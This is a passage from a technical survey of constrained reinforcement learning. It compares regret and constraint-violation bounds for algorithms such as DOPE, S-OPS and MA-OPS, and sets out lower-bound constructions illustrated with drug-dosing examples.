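The updates now converge to the wrong policy. At the new equilibrium, the term νλ, which pulls the multiplier λ toward zero, equals the excess expected cost, p − 0.5. For ν = 0.1, λ is about 0.577 and p is about 0.558. The expected cost then exceeds the threshold by about 0.058 for every patient, so the positive violation grows linearly again, though without oscillation.

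Lowering ν to 0.01 reduces the excess to 0.006, but if η stays at a tenth of ν, halving the distance from equilibrium takes about 70,000 patients. The learner must therefore choose ν to suit the length of the run.

In an episodic process, the entropy term reduces reward by at most νH log A per episode. It also adds two terms to the bound on each violation: ν times the cap on the Lagrange multipliers, and a term of order H²/ρ divided by that cap. The second term arises because, with several constraints, the proof bounds each violation only through the penalty it would incur with its multiplier at the cap. Müller and colleagues therefore let the cap grow with the length of the run, while ordinary primal-dual methods keep it fixed.

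They set ν = K^(−1/7), a step size proportional to K^(−5/7) and a cap proportional to K^(1/14). The remaining error per episode is of order K^(−1/14), so strong regret and positive violation are of order K^(13/14), which the paper rounds to K^0.93. This is barely sublinear. Ignoring all other factors, the error per episode is 0.37 after a million episodes and falls to 0.05 only after 1.6 · 10¹⁸.

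The theorem assumes Slater's condition. Both the step size and the cap in the theorem contain the Slater margin, although the paper describes the algorithm as needing no prior knowledge of the process.

The simulation results look better than what the theorem guarantees. Müller and colleagues used a random Markov decision process with five states, five actions and five steps, and made the costs conflict with the reward because the constraint would otherwise be easy to meet. The unregularised method kept violating the constraint, while the regularised method's oscillations died down. A larger step size made the unregularised method oscillate faster, but not more widely. The unregularised method did better, however, on signed totals, which let errors in opposite directions cancel.

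These results come from tuned settings. With the values from the theorem, the benefit would have taken many more episodes to appear.

### Regularisation that fades

Kitamura and colleagues remove the bias by shrinking the regularisation during the run. In episode k, their algorithm UOpt-RPGPD uses a regularisation weight of about k^(−1/7) and a step size of about k^(−11/14). The product of the two shrinks more slowly than 1/k, so the total pull towards equilibrium grows without bound and the learner can keep following the solution as it moves.

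They also change the exploration bonus. The usual bonus contains log K, where K is the planned length of the run. Their bonus instead contains the logarithm of the logarithm of the visit count, so the length doesn't have to be set in advance.

The guarantee is uniform-PAC (probably approximately correct). With probability at least 1 − δ, it bounds the number of episodes with an error above ε, simultaneously for every ε > 0. Here the bound is of order ε^(−7) for both the loss in reward and the violation. Only finitely many episodes can then exceed any given ε, so the latest policy converges.

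The limit also gives a regret bound. If at most C/ε⁷ episodes have an error above ε, the j-th largest error is at most (C/j)^(1/7). Summing these bounds for j from 1 to K shows that strong regret and positive violation are at most order K^(6/7).

The limit contains H²⁵, and the theorem has another term, independent of both ε and the process, that comes to about 10⁴⁵ episodes with the exponents above. The theorem establishes convergence, but these terms are too large to give a useful estimate of how long it takes.

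It again requires Slater's condition, and the upper bound on the Lagrange multiplier depends on the Slater margin. Kitamura and colleagues also assume that the rewards and costs are known, but expect no real difficulty in dropping this assumption.

Müller and colleagues remark that their 2024 proof establishes last-iterate convergence for an unknown process, while Kitamura and colleagues list that algorithm as lacking it. The claims seem to conflict because they treat ν differently as the number of episodes grows. When ν is chosen for a run of K episodes, the final policy improves as K increases, but extending a run without changing ν leaves the bias in place.

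Kitamura and colleagues tested each component of the algorithm on a random Markov decision process with 30 states. Without regularisation the algorithm oscillated, with the usual bonus it learned slowly, and with fixed settings it converged to a biased solution. The published curves show a single run, though other random seeds gave similar results.

### A price that jumps

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, reached √K without any regularisation. Their algorithm, CPD-PO, allows each price only two values, 0 and

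Λ = (H + 1)/ρ

After each episode, the method sets the Lagrange multiplier to Λ if the policy's optimistic cost estimate exceeds the threshold, and to 0 otherwise. It updates the policy gradually, using an existing algorithm for MDPs whose losses may change arbitrarily between episodes. This reverses the original dual loop, in which the multiplier changed gradually and the policy changed abruptly.

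For one constraint and known values, each policy faces the penalised reward

V_r(π) − Λ · max(V_c(π) − τ, 0)

An unsafe policy's reward can exceed r⋆ by at most H/ρ per unit of constraint violation, since the optimal Lagrange multiplier is at most H/ρ. The penalty is (H + 1)/ρ per unit, so the policy's penalised reward is below r⋆ by at least 1/ρ times its violation. No policy has a penalised reward above r⋆, so no episode can offset the shortfall from another.

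The policy-learning algorithm guarantees a total within Õ(√K) of that of any fixed policy under the same sequence of penalty weights. The best safe policy would earn at least r⋆ in every episode, because it never incurs a penalty. The played policies' shortfalls from r⋆ therefore add up to Õ(√K), and their sum bounds both the strong regret and 1/ρ times the positive violation. If the learner has to estimate costs and transitions, the estimation errors add further terms of order √K.

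In the two-dose example, ρ = 0.5 and Λ = 4. The penalised reward rises with slope 0.6 up to p = 0.5 and then falls with slope 3.4, so it peaks at the coin toss. Under the earlier exponential update with η = 0.01, a patient treated when the multiplier is 0 raises p by about 0.0015, and one treated when it is 4 lowers p by about 0.0085. Starting from 0.5, p never exceeds about 0.5015. Reducing η now does make the swings in p smaller.

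If each step has its own copy of S states, the bounds are, up to lower-order terms,

strong regret Õ( (m/ρ) · H⁴S√(AK) ), positive violation Õ( m · H⁴S√(AK) )

"Optimal" in the title refers to the growth with K. When any state can follow any other, the violation bound is mH² times OptCMDP's, or 400 times for one constraint and 20 steps. CPD-PO avoids the linear program but, unlike OptCMDP, needs ρ as an input. Stradi and colleagues bound only the totals, so their theorems allow an occasional bad episode no matter how long the run is.

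Müller and colleagues (2024) describe how the learner can also make most episodes strictly safe by lowering the threshold slightly. With a positive violation of √K, lowering the threshold by K^(−1/4) leaves at most about K^(3/4) episodes above the original threshold. Ignoring constants, a learner with a million episodes would lower the threshold by about 0.03 and exceed the original in at most about 3% of episodes.

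| Algorithm | How it handles the constraint | Strong regret and positive violation | What it needs to know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OptCMDP | linear program in every episode | √K | nothing beyond feasibility |
| OptAug-CMDP | squared penalty | √K | a baseline and its margin |
| Regularised primal-dual | fixed regularisation | K^(13/14) | Slater margin, for its settings |
| UOpt-RPGPD | shrinking regularisation | K^(6/7) | Slater margin, rewards and costs |
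| CPD-PO | price of 0 or Λ | √K | Slater margin |

Positive violation can also stop growing when no baseline is known. Zuo and Stradi list a 2025 algorithm, CV-OPS, that first searches for a policy with a margin comparable to ρ and breaks the constraint only during this search. Its positive violation is of order 1/ρ⁴ however long the run, and its regret still grows like √K, even if the rewards change arbitrarily between episodes. Counting only these factors, the violation is 16 for ρ = 0.5 and 160,000 for ρ = 0.05. The larger value is less than √K only in runs of more than 25 billion episodes.

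## Episodic processes with no violation in any episode

A learner with a known baseline can keep every round of a bandit safe, and likewise every episode of a decision process. Decision processes are harder because a policy's expected cost depends on which states it reaches, and the learner does not know the transition probabilities. Even if the learner knows the cost of every action in every state, it therefore cannot tell which policies are safe.

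Suppose a course of treatment lasts 20 weeks, and in the first week a drug may damage the patient's kidneys. If it does, the patient has side effects with a cost of 1 in each of the remaining 19 weeks. Otherwise, the patient has none. The expected total cost is 0.95 if the probability of damage is 0.05, and 1.9 if it is 0.10. An error of 0.05 in that probability therefore changes the expected total by 0.95, while an error of 0.05 in the first week's cost changes it by only 0.05.

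### Turning uncertain transitions into extra cost

Let P̂ be the learner's estimate of the true transition probabilities P. The value difference lemma, a standard identity for decision processes, states that a policy's true cost minus its cost under P̂ equals the expected sum, over the steps of an episode, of

Σ_{s′} ( P_h(s′ | s, a) − P̂_h(s′ | s, a) ) · V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the true expected cost from state s′ to the end of the episode, and the expectation is over trajectories that the policy generates under P̂. In the example, only the first step has an error, so the sum is 0.05 · 19 = 0.95.

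Since V(s′) is at most H, each visit to a state and action contributes at most H times the total error in the next-state probabilities. The learner can bound that error from its visit counts and add it to the cost:

pessimistic cost = estimated cost + error bar on the cost + H · (sum of the error bars on the next-state probabilities)

If the error bars hold, any policy whose total pessimistic cost under P̂ is at most τ also has a true cost of at most τ. The limit on pessimistic cost is linear in the occupancy measure, so the learner can still choose its policy by linear programming.

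### OptPess-LP

Liu, Zhou and colleagues use this construction in OptPess-LP. After N visits to a state and action at a given step, the algorithm gives every next-state probability the same error bar β, which is about 1/√N, ignoring logarithmic factors. With S states and H steps per episode, the pessimistic cost exceeds the estimated cost by (1 + SH)β. For 100 states and 20 steps this is 2,001β, so the extra cost falls to 1, the largest cost a step can have, after about 4 million visits.

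As in LC-LUCB, the learner compensates for the pessimism with a larger bonus on reward, equal to 1 + 4H/g times the extra cost. H appears because mixing with the baseline can now lose as much as H in reward. The proof compares the chosen policy with a mixture that selects π⋆ or the baseline by a coin toss at the start of the episode. Some ordinary policy has the same occupancy measure as this mixture, and therefore the same reward and cost, although the mixture itself is not an ordinary policy because its later actions depend on the toss.

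At first even the baseline fails the pessimistic test. The learner plays it anyway, until its pessimistic cost takes up less than half of the margin. From then on, policies close to the baseline pass the test too, and the learner can start to improve. With high probability no episode violates the constraint, and the regret is

Õ( H³√(S³AK)/g + H⁵S³A/min(g, g²) )

Liu, Zhou and colleagues also propose OptPess-PrimalDual, for a learner that knows some policy has margin g but doesn't know which one. It runs the primal-dual loop with optimistic rewards and costs, and lowers the threshold in episode k by ε_k, which is of order H²√(S³A/k). Its regret has the same order as that of OptPess-LP.

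The constant bounding its signed violation is very large. Until ε_k falls below g, the lowered threshold may be impossible to meet, and the proof allows a violation in every episode. This period lasts about H⁴S³A/g² episodes, which is 1.6 trillion for 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and g = 1.

### DOPE

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, made two changes to OptPess-LP. The first is a tighter error bar of about √(p(1 − p)/N) for a next state of probability p. If 100 next states are equally likely, each error bar is about 0.1/√N, so they add up to 10/√N instead of 100/√N. In general the sum is at most about √(S/N), which reduces the regret bound by a factor of √S to

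Õ( H³S√(AK)/g )

The second change lets the linear program also choose the most favourable transition probabilities in the confidence set, as OptCMDP does. This does not endanger safety, because the extra cost covers the difference between the true probabilities and any others in the set.

Bura and colleagues argue that OptPess-LP explores too little because only its rewards are optimistic. They compared it with DOPE in simulations of 20 runs each. In one, a base station sends data to a media player and must keep the player's buffer from running empty, while using the fast service in at most half of the time steps on average. The baseline used only 20% of this allowance. Neither algorithm violated the constraint, but OptPess-LP kept to the baseline for long stretches, and its regret was still growing linearly when DOPE's had slowed to √K growth. Since each algorithm used its own error bars,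 the simulations do not show how much of the improvement comes from optimism about transitions.

### DOPE+

DOPE still charges H for every error in a next-state probability, although the error matters only if the next states differ in the cost still to come. If a drug leads to one of two states with the same future cost, it makes no difference which of them is more likely. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, use this in their algorithm DOPE+. They subtract the mean of V(s′) before bounding the sum in the value difference lemma, which gives at most about

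√( S · variance / N )

per visit, where the variance is that of the cost still to come after the next transition. As in unconstrained learning, these variances add up to order H² per episode instead of H³. This saves a factor of √H, and the regret becomes

Õ( H^{5/2}S√(AK)/g + H⁵S³A/g² )

The variance depends on the policy, which the learner has not yet chosen when it computes the extra cost. Yu and colleagues therefore replace the variance with terms that do not depend on the policy. One of these terms is 4S√(HA/K) per step, which requires knowing K in advance and does not shrink with more visits. Over an episode it adds 4S√(H³A/K) to the pessimistic cost of every policy. The baseline can pass the test only if this is less than g, so K must exceed 16H³S²A/g². For the process with 100 states and g = 1, that is 12.8 billion episodes.

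Yu and colleagues also found a small gap in DOPE's proof, which assumes that the error bars never grow. They can grow when a rare next state occurs for the first time and its estimated probability rises from zero. Replacing the sum of the error bars with an upper bound that depends only on the visit count closes the gap without changing the rates.

In a simulation with three states and 30 steps, DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE over 200,000 episodes, and neither violated the constraint. The extra cost in the safety theorem includes a term 10⁴H²S²/N, which would still be about 400 per step after 200,000 visits, while the total cost of an episode is at most 30. The simulation therefore presumably used smaller constants, which the theorem does not cover.

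The table gives the order of the leading regret term and of the length of the opening phase on the baseline, for g up to 1. The last column gives that length for 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and g = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Leading regret term | Opening episodes on the baseline | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OptPess-LP | H³S^{3/2}√(AK)/g | H⁴S³A/g² | 1.6 trillion |
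| DOPE | H³S√(AK)/g | H⁴S²A/g² | 16 billion |
| DOPE+ | H^{5/2}S√(AK)/g | H³S²A/g² | 800 million |

The regret bound of DOPE+ still exceeds the optimal unconstrained rate √(SAH³K) by a factor of √S · H/g. The H/g comes from the constraint, and the √S comes from handling every next state separately. Liu, Li and Yang explain why the two known ways of removing the √S fail here. One requires the best policy to be optimal from every later step onwards, which π⋆ need not be. The other relies on backward induction, where the estimated value from step h + 1 onwards does not depend on the transition estimates at step h. This independence is lost because a policy chosen to meet a constraint on the whole episode depends on the transition estimates at every step.

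### S-OPS: rewards that change between episodes

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) applies hard enforcement to the setting of UCPD, where rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes but costs come from a fixed distribution. The learner sees rewards and costs only for the states and actions it visits, which is less feedback than in UCPD.

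Their algorithm S-OPS (safe optimistic policy search) does the following in each episode:

1. It keeps a candidate policy whose optimistic cost is at most τ. With high probability, every truly safe policy meets this condition.
2. It computes a pessimistic cost C for the candidate from upper bounds on the costs and on the probability of visiting each state and action. It caps C at H.
3. If C is at most τ, it plays the candidate. Otherwise it plays the candidate with probability g/(C − c₀) and the baseline of cost c₀ in the remaining cases, and follows the chosen policy for the whole episode.
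4. It estimates the loss, meaning one minus the reward, for each state and action. For those it visited, it divides the observed loss by an upper bound on the probability of the visit. For the others it records zero.
5. It shifts the candidate gradually away from actions with high estimated losses, while keeping its optimistic cost within the threshold.

Step 3 applies the mixing rule from linear bandits by choosing at random between the candidate and the baseline in each episode. With several constraints, the learner computes the candidate's probability for each one and uses the smallest. Because C is at most H, this probability is at least g/H from the first episode, so S-OPS needs no initial phase of running only the baseline. For H = 20 and g = 1, the learner tries the candidate at least once in 20 episodes on average.

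Without the lottery the algorithm is SV-OPS, which needs no baseline. Its regret and positive violation both grow more slowly than K.

### Why the margin enters only once

Stradi and colleagues proved a regret bound for S-OPS of order √K/g² for margins below 1, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the process. For g = 0.01 and a million episodes, √K/g² is 10 million, which is more than the number of episodes. Zuo and Stradi improved the bound to order √K/g without changing the algorithm.

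Let e be the amount by which the candidate's pessimistic cost exceeds τ, and λ the probability of playing the baseline. Since C − c₀ = g + e, the mixing rule gives λ = e/(g + e), or

λ · g = (1 − λ) · e

Each baseline episode loses at most H, so the total loss from playing the baseline is at most H times the sum of the λ values.

The original proof bounds λ by e/g and must then bound the sum of e over episodes. The learner reliably reduces e only by playing the candidate, which it does with probability at least g/H. The proof uses this minimum in every episode, which multiplies the sum by H/g and introduces the second factor of 1/g.

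But the learner plays the candidate this rarely only when e is large. In a one-step process with g = 0.01, the candidate's probability is about 2% for e = 0.5 but 50% for e = 0.01. Zuo and Stradi therefore keep the factor 1 − λ and write the loss as

H · Σ λ = (H/g) · Σ (1 − λ) · e

The excess e comes from estimation errors on the candidate's path. The learner follows that path and collects data there with probability 1 − λ, so the standard visit-counting argument bounds the weighted sum by order √K, with no further dependence on g.

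A rough count gives the same answer. Suppose e is about 1/√n after n runs of the candidate. The learner then plays the baseline e/g times, on average, before the next run. Over N runs this adds up to about 2√N/g baseline episodes.

The margin also affects how well the learner estimates losses, because it visits the candidate's states less often when it plays the baseline. These estimates become noisier by a factor of at most H/g, which again contributes only one factor of 1/g. If each step has its own copy of S states, the full bound is

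Õ( H³S√(AK)/g + H⁴S³A/g )

Its leading term has the same order as DOPE's, even though the rewards may now change arbitrarily. It requires only an upper bound on the baseline's cost.

This result and the next algorithm, MA-OPS, come from an October 2026 preprint. The other algorithms in this section appeared at conferences or in journals.

### MA-OPS: finding a better baseline safely

In the clinic that gives the high dose to 49% of patients, the baseline margin is 0.01, while the low dose has a margin of 0.5. S-OPS keeps returning to the clinic's policy throughout the run, even after the data show that the low dose is much safer. A better baseline would let it play its candidates more often.

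MA-OPS (margin-adaptive optimistic policy search) therefore looks for a safer baseline before it tries to earn reward. It starts with a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random and assumes that this policy has the largest possible cost. It plays a lottery between this policy and the known baseline until the random policy has run once. The search then repeats these steps:

1. **Optimistic search.** The learner finds the policy with the largest margin under the most favourable costs and transition probabilities. This is a linear program. Its value, ρ_high, is at least the true Slater margin ρ.
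2. **First stopping test.** If g is at least half of ρ_high, the learner keeps its original baseline and ends the search.
3. **Pessimistic evaluation.** Otherwise it computes the largest cost that the new policy could have under any plausible costs and transition probabilities. The threshold minus this cost is a lower bound, ρ_low, on the policy's margin.
4. **Second stopping test.** If ρ_low is at least half of ρ_high, the new policy becomes the baseline and the search ends.
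5. **Safe exploration.** Otherwise the learner plays the lottery between the new policy and the original baseline until the new policy has run once. It adds the data from that run and returns to step 1.

For example, if ρ_high is 0.18 and ρ_low is 0.05, the search continues because 0.05 is less than half of 0.18. When the two values reach 0.13 and 0.07, the search ends because 0.07 is more than half of 0.13. The true ρ lies between 0.07 and 0.13, so a baseline with a margin of at least 0.07 has at least half of the largest possible margin.

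After the search, the learner starts S-OPS from scratch with the better baseline for the remaining episodes. The lottery keeps every episode safe during the search, and S-OPS does so afterwards.

### How long the search takes

The bound on the search follows the gap ρ_high − ρ_low. Whenever the search continues, ρ_low is less than half of ρ_high, so the gap is larger than ρ/2. But the gap comes from estimation errors, and each run of a new policy reduces these. Over n such runs, the gaps add up to at most B√n, where B is of order H²S√A up to logarithms. As long as the search continues,

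n · ρ/2 < B√n, and therefore n < 4B²/ρ²

This counts only the runs of new policies. The learner also plays the original baseline, about e/g times for each such run, where e is again the policy's pessimistic excess over the threshold. Since ρ_high is positive, e is never more than the gap. The baseline episodes therefore number about

(1/g) · B√n ≤ 2B²/(gρ)

Because g is at most ρ, this bound also covers the first count, so the whole search takes order B²/(gρ) episodes. Using only the minimum probability g/H for the new policy would have given 1/(gρ²) instead. The improvement is the same as for S-OPS.

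Each episode of the search loses at most H. Afterwards, S-OPS has a baseline margin of at least ρ/2, so its regret is of order √K/ρ. Ignoring the size of the process, the total is

Õ( √K/ρ + 1/(gρ) )

which matches a lower bound in the same preprint. The small margin g now affects only a term that does not grow with K.

For g = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and a million episodes, the first term is 10,000 and the second is 1,000, for a total of 11,000, compared with 100,000 for S-OPS alone. If ρ is less than 2g, a search can gain little, and the first stopping test ends it once ρ_high has fallen to 2g.

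These figures leave out the factors of S, A and H, which make the search much longer in larger processes. With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, the same per-step margins give g = 0.2 and ρ = 2 per episode. The bound on the length of the search is then of order H⁴S²A/(gρ), or 40 billion episodes. In the full regret bound, Õ(H³S√(AK)/ρ + H⁵S³A/(gρ)), the second term is even larger, partly because it includes the lower-order term of S-OPS.

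### CV-OPS: searching without a baseline

CV-OPS (constant violation optimistic policy search), by Stradi and colleagues, violates the constraints only while it searches for a baseline policy. It treats the search as a game between two learning algorithms. One chooses policies to reduce the violation, and the other chooses the constraint that those policies violate most. The search stops when the regret guarantees of both algorithms imply that the learner has found a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2. The learner then uses this policy as the baseline for S-OPS.

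The table compares the bounds for g = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and K = 10⁶, omitting constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on the size of the process.

| Algorithm | Regret | Value | Positive violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S-OPS, original analysis | √K/g² | 10,000,000 | 0 |
| S-OPS, new analysis | √K/g | 100,000 | 0 |
| MA-OPS | √K/ρ + 1/(gρ) | 11,000 | 0 |
| CV-OPS | √K/ρ² + 1/ρ⁴ | 110,000 | 1/ρ⁴ = 10,000 |

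CV-OPS has a larger bound than MA-OPS, even though it may break the constraint during its search. The difference probably comes more from the analysis than from the problem. The √K/ρ² term in the CV-OPS bound comes from the original analysis of S-OPS. The new analysis of S-OPS would presumably reduce this term to √K/ρ, but Zuo and Stradi list only the original bound. The 1/ρ⁴ term comes from the search. The safe search of MA-OPS has a smaller bound whenever g is larger than ρ³ (0.001 in this example).

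## Regret that no safe learner can avoid

The regret bounds for hard enforcement all contain an inverse margin, such as √T/g for OPB or √K/ρ + 1/(gρ) for MA-OPS. A lower bound is an amount of regret that every learner with a given safety guarantee must reach or exceed on some problem. It therefore shows how much of the dependence on the margin is due to the problem rather than the algorithm.

### Two environments that look alike

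Suppose a new drug works better than every other treatment, and its mean toxicity is either exactly at the safety threshold or slightly above it. Giving the drug to everyone is the best policy in the first case but unsafe in the second. A learner with a safety guarantee must limit how often it gives the drug in the second case. Until its data distinguish the two cases, it must do the same in the first, where the limit is unnecessary and loses reward.

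To make this precise, let P and Q be the distributions of everything the learner observes in the two environments. The relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(data) · log( P(data) / Q(data) )

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q is the average, under P, of how strongly the data favour P over Q. It is zero if the two distributions are the same. The proofs use two of its properties.

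- It adds up over rounds. The total is the sum over actions of the expected number of pulls times the relative entropy of one pull. The learner's own choices add nothing, because it follows the same rule in both environments, and neither do actions whose rewards and costs are the same in both.
- It limits how differently the learner can behave. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities of any event under P and Q differ by at most √(KL(P‖Q)/2).

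For example, let each observed cost be 0 or 1, with mean 0.50 in one environment and 0.51 in the other. Each pull adds about 0.0002 to the KL divergence between the environments, so 500 pulls add 0.1. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event then differs between the environments by at most about 0.22. A learner that holds back with probability 0.95 in one environment must therefore hold back with probability at least about 0.73 in the other. Using an event's probability in one environment to bound its probability in the other is called a change of measure.

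### Testing an action that may be unsafe

For stochastic multi-armed bandits with a constraint on the policy, Pacchiano and colleagues prove that every algorithm has, on some problem, a regret of at least

max{ √((A − 1)T)/27, (1 − r₀)/(21g²) }

The √T term is the known lower bound without constraints. The margin term comes from a pair of environments that differ only in the cost of one arm. For a baseline reward of r₀ = 0.5 they look like this:

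| Arm | Mean reward | Cost in environment 1 | Cost in environment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.50 | τ − g | τ − g |
| Best but unsafe | 1.00 | τ + 2g | τ + 2g |
| Weak | 0.43 | τ − g | τ − g |
| Uncertain | 0.71 | τ + 2g | τ − g |

In environment 1, the best policy plays the baseline two thirds of the time and the unsafe arm one third of the time, which earns 0.67. In environment 2, the uncertain arm should take the baseline's place in this mixture, which raises the reward to 0.81. (The paper names the uncertain arm alone as the optimum of environment 2. The mixture is better, but the loss that the proof needs is the same.)

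A learner with low regret in environment 1 must usually play the baseline in at least half of the rounds. The same behaviour in environment 2 would lose about 0.11 per round. The learner therefore has to find out which environment it is in, which it can do only by pulling the uncertain arm. The two possible costs of that arm are 3g apart, so with standard normal noise each pull contributes 9g²/2 to the relative entropy. The proof shows that the total relative entropy must be at least 1/2, which takes at least 1/(9g²) pulls.

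Each of these pulls loses about 0.29 in environment 1, because it uses up room under the threshold that would yield more reward if used for the unsafe arm. For general r₀, the total loss is about (1 − r₀)/(16g²). The paper prints 2g² instead of 9g²/2 for the information per pull, but the corrected calculation still gives slightly more than the theorem claims. For g = 0.05, the corrected calculation gives 44 pulls and a regret of about 13.

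The theorem assumes that the learner's policy is safe in every round. The proof uses only the average of the T policies, so it also covers a learner whose signed violation is at most zero at the end of the run. A version for linear bandits, with d√T/(8e²) as its first term, treats each probability distribution over the arms as a single action.

The margin term requires about 22/g² rounds and does not grow after that. OPB's upper bound, of order (1 − r₀)√(AT)/g, keeps growing with T, so for a fixed number of arms the two have the same order only when T is near 1/g². With g = 0.05 and a million rounds, 1/g² is 400 while √T/g is 20,000. Pacchiano and colleagues left open whether the quadratic dependence on g is optimal. In their construction no arm is safer than the baseline, so the two margins g and ρ are equal and their effects can't be separated.

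### An action at the edge of the threshold

Zuo and Stradi close most of this gap with a problem that has three actions and one constraint. Each episode has one step, so it is a single bandit round. The threshold is 1/2, and ε = 1/(8√T).

| Action | Reward | Cost in environment 1 | Cost in environment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 1/2 | 1/2 − g | 1/2 − g |
| Safest | 1/2 | 1/2 − ρ | 1/2 − ρ |
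| Tempting | 1 | 1/2 + ε | 1/2 |

In environment 1 the tempting action is slightly too costly, so the learner has to mix in something safer. Even with the safest action, it must play something other than the tempting action with probability at least

ε / (ε + ρ)

in every round. A smaller ρ makes this probability larger, because each safe pull then offsets less of the excess.

In environment 2 the tempting action is safe, and the learner should always play it. But one pull contributes at most 4ε² to the relative entropy, so T pulls contribute at most 4Tε² = 1/16. By Pinsker's inequality, probabilities in the two environments differ by less than 1/4. With probability at least 3/4 − δ, the learner therefore holds back as much in environment 2 as it has to in environment 1, and it loses 1/2 each time. Its regret is at least

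T · ε / (2(ε + ρ)) ≥ √T / (32ρ)

The choice of ε is a tradeoff, because a larger ε would force the learner to hold back more but would also be detectable within T rounds.

With a million rounds, ε is 0.000125. For ρ = 0.1, the learner holds back in about 1,250 rounds and loses about 620. For ρ = 0.01, it holds back in about 12,300 rounds and loses about 6,200.

The rewards in this construction are deterministic and the same in every round and both environments, so a learner that knew them from the start would still have this regret. The factor 1/ρ therefore doesn't come from rewards changing between episodes, and algorithms for stochastic rewards can't avoid it either. If the two safer actions earn r₀ instead of 1/2, the same calculation gives (1 − r₀)√T/(16ρ). Thus, when the baseline is the safest available policy, OPB has the best possible dependence on T, g and 1 − r₀, up to logarithms.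 For margins up to 1/8, this bound also exceeds the margin term of Pacchiano and colleagues at every T that their theorem covers.

The result is consistent with what is known about finding a safe policy. The average loss per round is about 1/(ρ√T), so reducing it to ε₀ takes T of order 1/(ε₀²ρ²) rounds. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a lower bound for strict feasibility with the same dependence on the accuracy ε₀ and the margin ρ.

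### How much violation removes the factor 1/ρ

Zuo and Stradi require every round to be safe with probability at least 1 − δ. In the paper that introduced S-OPS, Stradi and colleagues had already proved a lower bound of order √K/ρ for decision processes with changing rewards. That bound requires only that an algorithm's positive violation grow more slowly than √K, which is a weaker condition.

The three-action problem shows why √K is the threshold. A learner that always plays the tempting action in environment 1 violates the constraint by a total of Tε = √T/8. If its guarantee allows that much violation, it can play that action in every round. If the guarantee allows only √T/16, the learner has to offset the other half of the excess, and half of the regret bound remains.

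The known algorithms are consistent with this. OptCMDP has a violation of order √K, and its regret bound does not depend on the margin. CV-OPS keeps its violation constant, so some factor of 1/ρ in its regret is unavoidable. Gangrade and colleagues prove that either regret or violation must still grow like √T even when violations of order √T are allowed, but their lower bound has no factor of 1/ρ.

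The calculation sums costs over the whole run, so it also applies to signed violation. A primal-dual learner that lowers its threshold to bring the signed violation down to zero with high probability must therefore also incur a factor of 1/ρ in its regret on some problems.

Genalti, Stradi and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs*, separate the cost of the constraint from the ordinary cost of learning. They study the bandit version of the problem that S-OPS solves, with losses that may change arbitrarily and a policy that must be safe in every round, but the learner knows the policy with the largest margin, so that g = ρ. Write ℓ_t(π) for the loss of policy π in round t, π₀ for the baseline and π⋆ for the best safe policy in hindsight. Apart from factors such as A and ρ, the regret of their algorithm SOLB has two terms:

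√( Σ_t (ℓ_t(π₀) − ℓ_t(π⋆))² ) and √( Σ_t ℓ_t(π⋆) )

If the baseline is as good as π⋆ in every round, the first sum is zero, because mixing in the baseline then adds no regret. If π⋆ has almost no loss, the second sum is small. A lower bound in the same paper shows that both terms are necessary. According to Zuo and Stradi, this lower bound is of order √T/ρ in the worst case.

In environment 2 of the three-action problem, all of the regret comes from the constraint. The best action has no loss, so the second term is zero. The safest action loses 1/2 in every round, so the first term is √T/2.

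### Leaving a baseline with a small margin

Zuo and Stradi use a different pair of environments to show what a learner loses when its known baseline is much less safe than the best available policy, a case the arguments so far don't cover. The baseline has reward 0 and cost 1/2 − g. Two drugs both have reward 1. One has cost 1/2 − ρ and the other 1/2 + 2ρ, and the environments differ only in which drug has which cost. A learner that knew which drug was safe would give it to everyone.

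Let p be the total probability with which a policy uses the two drugs. Adding up the policy's expected costs in the two environments gives

(1 − 2g)(1 − p) + (1 + ρ)p = 1 − 2g + (ρ + 2g)p

If the policy is safe in both environments, this sum is at most 1, and so

p ≤ 2g / (ρ + 2g)

For g = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, the learner may try the drugs on about 2% of patients. It can't do better by favouring one drug, since that drug may be the unsafe one.

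Each trial is fairly informative, because the two possible costs of a drug are 3ρ apart. It contributes at most 48ρ² to the relative entropy. Since p is at most 2g/ρ, a round contributes on average at most

(2g/ρ) · 48ρ² = 96gρ

After 1/(768gρ) rounds, the total is still below 1/8, so the probability of any event differs by at most 1/4 between the two environments. The information from each trial grows as ρ², but a larger ρ also forces the learner to run fewer trials, so the total grows only linearly in ρ.

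The learner might abandon these cautious policies early, by luck or by design. The proof therefore looks at the first policy that is unsafe in at least one of the environments. In each environment, the learner may choose a policy that is unsafe there with probability at most δ. Up to that choice its data have nearly the same distribution in both, so the total probability of making it within the first 1/(768gρ) rounds is at most 1/4 + 2δ. Otherwise the learner stays near the baseline throughout. For g ≤ ρ/4, p is at most 1/3, so the learner loses at least 2/3 per round, and its regret is at least

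1 / (1152gρ)

The constant is very small. For g = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, the guaranteed regret is only about 9, although 1/(gρ) is 10,000. A rough count suggests a larger loss. With these margins, each trial contributes about 0.19 toward the total of about 3 needed to be 95% sure which drug is safe. At a trial rate of 2%, the average contribution is about 0.0037 per round, so reaching that total takes roughly 800 rounds.

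Zuo and Stradi combine both constructions into a single bound of order √T/ρ + 1/(gρ), which holds for margins up to 1/8 and at least 1/(gρ) rounds. The bound does not require one problem to be hard in both ways, because the larger of the two terms is always at least half their sum. The term 1/(gρ) is larger only while T is below 1/g², which in the example means between 10,000 and a million rounds.

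This also partly answers the question Pacchiano and colleagues left open. When g = ρ, the extra term is 1/g², as in their bound. When a safer policy exists, MA-OPS reduces the term to 1/(gρ). For g = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, this is 10,000 instead of 1,000,000.

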